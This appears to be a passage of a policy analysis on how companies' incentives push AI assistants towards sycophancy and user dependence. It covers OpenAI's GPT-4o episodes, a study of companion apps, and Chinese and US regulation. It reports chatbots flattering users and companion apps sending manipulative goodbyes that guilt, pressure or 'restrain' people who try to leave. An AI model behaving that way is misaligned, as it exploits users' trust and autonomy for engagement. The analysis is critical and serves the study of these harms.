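How much lower users rate a more distant assistant depends heavily on when a company asks them. Suppose a developer would accept a loss of up to six points in engagingness to reduce attachment. The distant assistant loses 11 points in first-session ratings but only 4 in twentieth-session ratings, so the developer would reject it based on the first and accept it based on the twentieth. Preference models mostly learn from people comparing replies they have only just read, so they capture something close to the first-session rating.

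A company could correct for this fairly cheaply by giving each version to a few thousand volunteers for a month and choosing between the versions using only the last week's ratings. This wouldn't require any measure of well-being, and the trial by Kirk and colleagues shows that about 2,000 people are enough to detect differences of this size.

Waiting a month to collect ratings would do less about sycophancy, because the advantage of sycophantic responses didn't fade in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. Delayed ratings, like those in the shopping experiment, also help with false beliefs only if the user eventually learns the truth. Otherwise, the developer needs a judge who can check the facts.

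The company also has to choose the right measure. Enjoyment ratings show how much users like an assistant, while return visits and renewed subscriptions may mostly show how much they want to use it. In the steering trial, people's enjoyment of the friendlier models declined, but at the end of the month they still expected to seek more AI companionship than people with distant models did. A company that judged versions by how often users came back could therefore keep choosing the friendlier one long after users had stopped enjoying it much more than a more distant one. The trial fixed the number of conversations, so it can't show how large this effect would be.

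### Whether users simply want to defer

Sharma and colleagues also suggest that disempowering conversations may get high approval because of "a robust human desire to defer". People may like having someone else decide, and they may have good reasons. The researchers point out that adults sometimes freely give others authority over them. By their definition, deferring is harmful only if it leaves someone with false beliefs or leads them to judge or act against their own values. In the conversations where Claude gave moral verdicts, users had almost always asked for them. If this explanation is right, an assistant that holds back its opinion denies people something they want.

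The idea that users want to defer to the assistant fits some of the evidence better than the rest. The participants in Cheng and colleagues' live chat had already acted, so they weren't handing over a decision, and they preferred the assistant that endorsed what they had done. The people who chose Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic version were more likely than others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Someone who wants to defer should care a good deal about the quality of the advice, whereas these people seem to have wanted agreement with their own opinion.

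A thumbs-up also doesn't show whether a user wants a second opinion or wants to hand over the decision. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) similarly distinguishes consulting an adviser from authorising it to act, and cites research suggesting that people may be especially reluctant to delegate decisions with moral consequences. The worried user may want the assistant's opinion of her email and still want the final say.

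Using an assistant can also make people want to use it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them one or the other. People rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had chosen the AI. But talking to it for five minutes made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had wanted a human. In another study, 981 people talked to an AI every day for 28 days, and their preferences shifted from humans towards AI when the conversations became personal.

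A user's stated wish to defer is weak evidence if she has only known an assistant that decides for her. Preferences stated before people have used an assistant are also weak evidence. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed people about imagined everyday tasks and warns that their preferences may change once they experience an AI's real errors and benefits.

A better test would be to give the worried user a month with an assistant that first asks for her own view of each email, then let her choose between it and the one that simply reassures her. She would need the month because people in the steering trial took time to like the distant models. If she still preferred immediate reassurance, the company would have a much stronger reason to believe she wanted it.

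## ChatGPT after GPT-4o and the commercial cost of restraint

Many ChatGPT users protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model in 2025, which gives some idea of the commercial cost of restraint. OpenAI described its main decisions in public posts. Evidence about the effect on growth is less certain because it comes mostly from leaked memos and unnamed employees.

### GPT-4o and return visits

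GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reposts a Wall Street Journal article by Sam Schechner and colleagues on how OpenAI trained it. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and training favoured the kind they picked. People who worked on the model said that early versions trained heavily on these choices were little better at science or reasoning. But those versions did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for one.

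By April 2025, the rate at which users came back each day or week had become an important measure inside OpenAI. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that the company tested several candidate updates on some of its users that month. According to four employees, users preferred a version that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it flattered people and did too much to keep them talking.

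OpenAI's account of the episode doesn't mention return visits. The company thought several changes, including the thumbs-up reward, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept flattery in check. It promised to block future launches if a model behaved badly, even when user trials looked good.

When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back to a version from late March. That version was also sycophantic, but the company didn't want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding. Restraint can therefore mean giving up capability, even if the two don't conflict in principle, because a model update often changes personality and abilities together.

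### GPT-5 and the protest

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose author said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restored the old model for paying subscribers. He later admitted the company had botched the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

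According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*, the cheapest plan that included GPT-4o cost $20 a month. Anyone who wanted to keep talking to the model had to pay, so OpenAI now had a direct financial interest in people's attachment to it.

The protest doesn't show how many users would have left. It also wasn't only about warmth, since some subscribers wanted GPT-4o for creative work and others thought GPT-5 was a disappointing advance.

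### Growth targets after the safety changes

In October 2025, the month OpenAI announced its training against emotional reliance, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange". Four employees with access to the company's internal messages told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he wrote that OpenAI faced unprecedented competitive pressure and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by year's end.

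That 5% could have come from new users or from existing users opening ChatGPT more often. If the average user opened it on three days a week, one extra day about every seven weeks would have been enough. Someone who has found a new use for the assistant and someone who has begun to need it at night count equally toward a daily target.

In December, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff in a memo to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to the Journal article that Low reposts. The reporters took him to mean one-click feedback among other signals, while his own example was reaching the top of LM Arena. An unnamed person who had worked on GPT-4o said training on such signals had produced a "wow" rise in daily users. OpenAI replied that it balances user feedback with expert review and safety systems, and had already adjusted training so that feedback wouldn't have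 too much influence.

The effect of GPT-5's colder personality on growth is harder to establish. The Information reported in early 2026 that ChatGPT had 910 million weekly users, short of the billion OpenAI's leaders had hoped for by the end of 2025. Growth had slowed after GPT-5 came out. The leaders told investors that growth had recovered thanks to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which were both warmer and better at office work. Because both changes came in the same updates, nobody can say how much the warmth contributed.

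Competition also affects OpenAI's sales. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays unnamed sources' claims that OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets after Anthropic gained ground in coding and business markets, and that it was still losing too many subscribers. Those markets have little to do with companionship. OpenAI has since passed a billion weekly users with models it trains to discourage emotional reliance, so this training evidently doesn't prevent growth, though it may slow it.

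### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that their feedback had shaped the personality of its successors (OpenAI, 2026). *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates that 0.1% was about 100,000 people. The percentage understates the model's appeal because it is a share of all users, most of whom weren't paying for access to GPT-4o.

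The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that gives another reason for retiring GPT-4o. In internal meetings, OpenAI officials said they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer models. A California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits against the company over suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and a killing. More than 20,000 people signed petitions about the retirement, and one man credited GPT-4o with talking him out of suicide. His account and the lawsuits could both be accurate, but neither shows how the model affected its users on average.

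The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going eight months after the model was withdrawn. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes a supporter's proposal that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that others could run it. OpenAI would no longer have to pay to run GPT-4o, but any company could then offer it to the people most attached to it, without OpenAI's monitoring.

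*OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that the model's fans mourned too when OpenAI set the date in November 2026. GPT-5.6 had scored well when OpenAI tested it for emotional reliance before release. Its fans also considered the replacement inferior, so their complaints may have been about quality. Still, people can evidently miss a model that passed such a test.

### What OpenAI counts as success

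OpenAI played down the importance of engagement three days before the GPT-5 launch, after months of criticism.

OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. But it also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and hopes they will "subscribe for the long haul".

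A recovering user affects these measures differently. Suppose the worried user writes to ChatGPT for 15 minutes every evening, then learns to judge her own emails and uses it only twice a week, for recipes and tax. The table is based on an assumed rate of one advertisement every five minutes.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes a week | 105 | 30 |
| Days a week on which she returns | 7 | 2 |
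| Advertisements a week | 21 | 6 |
| Counts as a weekly user | Yes | Yes |
| Subscription | Paid | Paid, if two visits are worth the price |

If she recovers and uses ChatGPT less, her time on it, her daily returns and the advertising revenue she brings in all fall. The weekly and monthly user counts fall only if she stops altogether. A company that wanted to weaken its incentive to foster dependence could therefore start by setting its growth targets in weekly or monthly users.

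A flat subscription brings in the same revenue however often a subscriber uses ChatGPT, and each visit adds to OpenAI's computing costs. But a subscriber who feels unable to do without ChatGPT may be less likely to cancel. SpaceDaily reports that when OpenAI announced advertising in January 2026, it promised to "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". OpenAI could keep that promise and still earn more from advertisements by getting people to return more often.

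### Farewell messages in companion apps

Companion apps depend more directly on attachment, and some try to hold on to users who are leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six apps by having a language model play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say goodbye. The study collected 200 farewell replies from each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59.0% for PolyBuzz. Replika's rate was 31.0% and Character.AI's was 26.5%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness and sold no premium extras, produced no manipulative replies.

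The researchers then tested five of the six tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received a randomly chosen reply. In another, 1,137 Americans read a similar exchange in an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent afterwards | Intent to stop using the app (0–100) |
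|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Claims that leaving would hurt the chatbot | 21.1% | 0.93 | 70.0 |
| Presses the user to respond | 19.8% | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Restrains the user, for example by "grabbing" an arm | 13.4% | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

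When the chatbot hinted that it had more to say ("before you go, I want to say one more thing"), people sent about 16 times as many messages. Curiosity explained much of this increase. Anger explained some of the extra messages under every tactic, but not the extra time, probably because annoyed people sent a short retort and left. Enjoyment explained none of the extra engagement. About three quarters of the people who kept writing repeated that they wanted to go.

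The absolute gain is small. The hint kept people for an extra 82 seconds, but only 11.5% of conversations in Flourish's records contained a goodbye. At that rate, using the hint at every goodbye would lengthen the average conversation by about nine seconds. The gain would be larger among heavy users, who say goodbye more often.

The crude tactics probably cost a company more than they bring in, since people said they would be much more likely to leave. People recognised the most effective tactic, the hint, as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they were no more inclined to stop using the app, warn others or want the company sued. The neutral reply in that experiment was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which may itself have put people off and hidden a small backlash against the hint. What people say they would do with an imaginary app is also weak evidence of what customers do.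 Still, a company that tested these messages for both engagement and backlash would choose the hint.

Companion companies have also found that restraint can hurt users who are already attached. De Freitas and colleagues note that users described something like grief when Replika removed erotic roleplay. Replika had earlier built its companions on OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's staff worried about users who said they needed the companions to manage depression, and the two companies stopped working together. In 2021, OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. By late 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was planning to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT itself.

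### Two firms that each gain from attachment

An invented example shows why a company might foster attachment even if it would rather not. Firms A and B each have 100 users, and each user brings in £10 a month. Either firm can make its assistant foster slightly more attachment, which raises income to £11 per user through extra visits and advertisements. If only one firm does this, ten of the other firm's users also switch to it because its assistant is more enjoyable at first. After some months, users rate their lives at 7 out of 10 with a restrained assistant and 6 with one that fosters more attachment.

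| | B is restrained | B is attaching |
|---|---|---|
| A is restrained | A £1,000, B £1,000 | A £900, B £1,210 |
| A is attaching | A £1,210, B £900 | A £1,100, B £1,100 |

Firms A and B each earn more with a chatbot that encourages attachment, whatever the other does. So both choose it, and all 200 users end up at 6 although they would prefer to be at 7. This can happen without either firm intending harm, if each tests two versions and keeps the one that more people come back to, as OpenAI did with HH.

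### When restraint pays

The argument fails if attachment costs a firm more than it brings in, which here is at most £210 a month. Bad publicity could cost that much. In April 2025, public mockery helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw HH within days. But people noticed HH because it praised absurd business ideas. They would probably not notice an assistant that encouraged only slightly more attachment, and in August the public pressed for more warmth.

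Liability could also make restraint more profitable. A 1% chance each month of paying £25,000 in damages would be enough, because its expected cost is £250 a month. But the lawsuits against OpenAI concern deaths and breakdowns, and the worried user would find it much harder to prove in court that an assistant had caused her to stop calling her sister.

Institutional buyers can change what a firm earns money from. If a university paid £12 per student for a restrained version of the assistant for 100 students, the firm would earn £1,200, more than the £1,100 it gets when both firms are attaching. The university would need a way to check that the version was restrained. An employer might not care whether the assistant is restrained, since it benefits from work that employees finish with the assistant even if they could no longer do it alone.

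Users could also choose a restrained assistant before they become attached to another one. If 11 users moved to the restrained firm instead of ten leaving it, an attaching firm with a restrained rival would earn £979, less than the £1,000 it would earn if it were restrained too. A restrained firm with an attaching rival would earn £1,110, slightly more than the £1,100 it would earn if it were attaching too. To make this choice, users would need to know how each assistant affects people after several months, and they can't learn that from a free trial or a first-session rating.

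How firms charge also affects whether they would welcome a common limit. Suppose two firms sell only flat £10 subscriptions, and an assistant that encourages attachment draws extra visits that cost 50p per user in computing. If only one firm offered such an assistant, it would earn £1,045, so each would still be tempted. But if both did, each would earn £950, less than the £1,000 each would earn if neither did. Both firms would then have a reason to support a rule that bound them equally. Firms that earned the extra £1 from advertisements would have a reason to oppose it.

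## Laws that forbid dependence as a design goal

In July 2026, China began enforcing rules that bar companies offering AI companionship to its public from making users' dependence a goal. American states have mostly regulated what companion chatbots write about suicide and how they treat minors.

### What the Chinese rules forbid

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the rules on 10 April 2026 as Order No. 21, effective 15 July. The rules, available in Japanese translation as シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research unless these involve such interaction.

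Article 8 forbids pandering to users so much that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and harms their real relationships. Article 10 forbids providers from making it a "service goal" to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence. A regulator therefore has to prove harm to users under Article 8 and the company's aim under Article 10. In the worried user's case, proving a violation of Article 8 would require evidence that the assistant's reassurance led her to stop calling her sister. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reads Article 8 more broadly, as covering either dependence or damaged relationships, which would make a violation easier to prove.

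The rules also prescribe parts of the interface. If a provider finds that a user is becoming excessively dependent, it must remind her, with a pop-up or something equally noticeable, that an AI wrote the content. After every two hours of continuous use, it must remind her to watch the time. When she asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and not keep talking to make her stay, which should rule out the manipulative farewells found in companion apps.

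The worried user would get little from the reminders. She writes for 15 minutes an evening, so she would never reach two hours, and she already knows she is talking to an AI.

The draft, which the Cyberspace Administration released for consultation on 27 December (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025), was broader and covered any emotional interaction with a humanlike AI, not just continuing interaction. According to ForkLog, citing Reuters, it also required providers to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were. The final text requires providers to be able to warn of excessive dependence, but doesn't explicitly require them to assess each user. Since the pop-up is due only once a provider has found signs of dependence, providers have some reason not to search thoroughly for them.

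### Enforcement and the companies' response

The fines are small. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can fine a company up to 100,000 yuan for a serious violation or for refusing to correct one, and up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if the violation harms someone's life or health. Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026, so the maximum fine would be less than a thousandth of a yuan per user. A company would fear the other penalties much more than a fine, because regulators can order a service to close and app stores must act against apps that break the rules.

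Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen removed their user-made AI characters around the day the rules took effect, and Tencent's Yuanbao had done so two weeks earlier. In 南都N视频's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026), the law professor Zhang Linghan explains that the platforms had too many characters to check individually, so closing the feature was safer. She also points out that nobody has set a quantitative standard for "inducing addiction".

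The same report describes enforcement against smaller apps. After the report's journalists found sexualised characters and a youth mode that users could skip with one tap, a district regulator in Hangzhou had the companion app EchoMe taken down for changes. A commentator says a Shanghai campaign removed 14,000 AI characters. *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (彭, 2026) reports that in July the national regulator began a four-month campaign that covers suggestive AI characters and checks whether apps' modes for minors work. These actions mainly concern sexual content and the protection of minors, which inspectors can check by opening an app. They don't show whether a regulator could prove that a company had made dependence its goal.

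### How American state laws compare

Just Security compares the Chinese rules with several state laws. The table lists separately what each measure requires of training, replies and the rest of the product.

| Measure | Training objective | Reply | Interface and reporting | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules | No goal of inducing dependence or replacing social interaction | No excessive pandering; support in a crisis | AI labels, time reminders, easy exit; safety reports to regulators | All users, with extra rules for minors and older people |
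| California's SB 243 | No rule | Safeguards against suicide and self-harm content, and against sexual content for minors | Disclosure that the user is talking to an AI; break reminders every three hours for known minors; annual reports from July 2027 | All users, with extra rules for minors |
| New York's S3008C | No rule | Detection of suicidal thoughts and referral to crisis services | Reminders that the user is talking to a computer | All users |
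| Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546, from January 2027 | No rule | Safeguards against suicide, self-harm and sexual exploitation; no messages that simulate abandonment to minors | No manipulative reward loops for minors | All users, but the rules on manipulation cover only minors |

Washington and Oregon come closest to the Chinese approach because they ban techniques that work by fostering attachment. A regulator can look for messages that simulate abandonment without proving why the model wrote them. But neither law would stop an assistant from kindly reassuring an adult every night. California's annual reports will include the number of referrals to crisis services, but not how many users contacted those services.

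### Proving what a company was aiming at

Let R again stand for everything a developer rewards and D for measured dependence. A ban on dependence as a goal clearly rules out training that maximises

R + μD

with μ above zero, because that rewards dependence directly. Probably no company would write such a formula. It could instead put return visits into R and leave D out, and dependence might rise just as much. The target for daily users in OpenAI's "Code Orange" memo shows how a growth goal can leave dependence unmentioned.

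A regulator could start by asking for the definition of the reward. This would reveal any bonus for return visits or long conversations, but a developer that discloses its use of a preference model may not know how much that model favours attachment. Large Chinese services must file a safety report on topics including training data, crisis handling and time spent. The list of required topics doesn't mention the reward, and Just Security points out that it doesn't include dependence as a separate category either.

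Records of A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions to different users, would be more revealing because they show what it chose when two aims conflicted. Suppose a company tests two versions for three months:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who return every day | 40% | 42% |
| Users who say they couldn't cope without it | 3.0% | 3.6% |

If the company launches version B, the first row shows that it wanted more visits, and the second shows that it knew about the extra dependence and accepted it. The company could still argue that dependence was a side effect and not a goal. If it had never measured dependence, there would be no evidence that it knew. A law that punishes only a proven goal therefore gives companies a reason not to measure dependence.

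A law could avoid this by requiring the measurement and forbidding a launch that raises dependence by more than a set amount. The ban would then be a constraint on D, and the regulator would no longer have to prove what anyone intended. Detecting the difference in the table with 80% power would take about 13,900 people per version. ChatGPT and Doubao easily have enough users for this. An app with 100,000 monthly users, the level at which China requires a safety report, would need answers from more than a quarter of its users to compare two versions.

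Internal targets and staff bonuses could provide further evidence, but only if someone has the power to demand them. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions. Just Security reports that almost a year later the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action. Mandatory disclosure would also expose trade secrets and might lead staff to write less down. Letting companies file the information confidentially would help protect trade secrets, and requiring them to run tests would help make up for missing records.

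### Inferring a reward from conversations

Outsiders who can't see a chatbot's reward can try inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain the chatbot's behaviour. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) applied this method to about 47,000 turns of conversation with three chatbots.

The researchers used donated conversations that met their criteria, 98 from Character.AI users and 47 from Replika users. They also used 386 conversations from another 110 people, who had talked once a week for four weeks to a GPT-4.1 chatbot that remembered earlier sessions.

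A language model sorted each user message into one of five states, such as inner distress or asking for help, and each reply into one of seven actions, such as practical advice or a follow-up question. The researchers then estimated how often each action led from one state to another, and fitted a reward for every combination of state and action. The fitted reward gives each action a long-run value Q, and the probability of choosing action a in state s is proportional to

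exp(Q(s, a))

If a chatbot answers distress with a question 60% of the time and with advice 30% of the time, the Q for the question is higher than the Q for advice by ln 2, or about 0.69. The researchers call the full set of probabilities the chatbot's response policy.

When users described inner distress, GPT-4.1 was 30 percentage points more likely than Replika to offer practical help, and 25 points more likely than Character.AI. Replika mostly asked questions. Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1's probability of answering inner distress with a follow-up question fell by about 8 points a week, while its probability of setting a boundary, pushing back or referring the user elsewhere rose by nearly 4 points a week. Boundaries and referrals made up 92% of that rise.

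Chu and colleagues see this as gradual disengagement from people in distress. A regulator enforcing a ban on dependence might see the same change as good behaviour, since the assistant increasingly limited its role and pointed users to outside help. The method can detect the change, but it can't show which interpretation is right because it doesn't measure what happened to the users.

The method also cannot recover the training objective, as the researchers state. It estimates a reward that would explain the whole product, including its instructions and safety filters. An assistant trained for high ratings and one trained for daily return visits might both comfort a distressed user 80% of the time, and their transcripts would look the same.

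The comparison between products mixes donated chats with a controlled study, and a few very long conversations supply most of Replika's turns. The labelling model found only about a third of the replies that human annotators had marked as boundaries, pushback or referrals. On new conversations, the method predicted replies about as well overall as counting which reply followed which kind of message, though it did better in rare states. An auditor could therefore get much of the benefit by counting. A regulator could use either approach to detect that a product had changed between two releases and decide which internal records to request.

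### Compliance for show

The easiest duties to inspect are also the easiest to meet without reducing dependence. For example, a company can show the two-hour reminder on time, and the user can dismiss it unread. The rules don't define "continuous use", so a company might restart the clock after a five-minute break. In *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (钟, 2026), the education professor Yao Rong argues that pop-ups and a mode for minors don't prove that a platform has done its duty. He also wants regulators to ask whether the design encourages users to keep talking and whether the platform acts on the risks it finds.

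After the rules took effect, journalists at 南都N视频 found that the app 喵呜小手机 had added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters, including one described as a 16-year-old girl.

A company can also move attached users from one product to another. When ByteDance closed the characters in Doubao, it directed their users to Maoxiang, its app for chatting with AI characters. That makes Doubao look more like a tool, but ByteDance may have just as many attached users. The rules could also cover a work assistant that nobody designed as a companion. The worried user asks for help with work emails, which sounds like an excluded use, yet she returns every night for reassurance. Zhang Linghan considers continuing emotional interaction the deciding test, and this user's conversations could meet it.

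### Lonely users, speech and privacy

Some people lost a companion they relied on. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes Li Linlin, 24, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and never got to say goodbye. In 中国新闻周刊's *“擦边”，一夜终结* (2026), a woman recreated her boyfriend, who had died in a car crash, as a character on Doubao, and learned four days after finishing that the character would disappear.

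The companies chose to close these services. The rules don't ban companions for adults, and they encourage AI company for older people. But the ban on designing for dependence is vague, which makes closure the easiest way to comply. The rules require notice before a planned closure but don't specify how much, and Doubao's users had less than two weeks. A minimum of several months, with time to reduce use gradually, would protect people like Li better, much as a therapist plans the end of treatment.

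A ban on excessive pandering also gives officials a say in private conversations, and Article 8 lists it alongside a ban on content that violates "core socialist values." Xin (辛, 2026), a researcher at Fudan University, compares the Chinese draft with the laws of California and New York in *价值嵌入与程序防御*. She finds that the American approach leaves the relationship to the user and intervenes only in extreme cases, while the Chinese approach builds social values into the design. A narrower law could answer much of the objection to official influence by forbidding companies to reward a model for return visits or to obstruct users who want to leave. It wouldn't prohibit any opinion or kind of character. But a reward affects what a model writes, so an American company could still challenge the law as a restriction on speech.

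Enforcement also reduces users' privacy. 钟 found that apps including EVE and MoMood now ask adults for their name, identity number and an emergency contact's phone number. To detect dependence, a company would also have to analyse months of intimate conversations. China's rules require companies to get separate consent before training models on sensitive personal information from chats, even when the aim is to train an assistant to foster less dependence.

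A law can require time reminders and an easy exit without requiring companies to monitor users for signs of dependence. A regulator could also compare versions of an assistant by surveying volunteers instead of having companies monitor everyone. This would protect most users' privacy, but it wouldn't identify individual users who are withdrawing from other people, such as someone who has stopped calling her sister.
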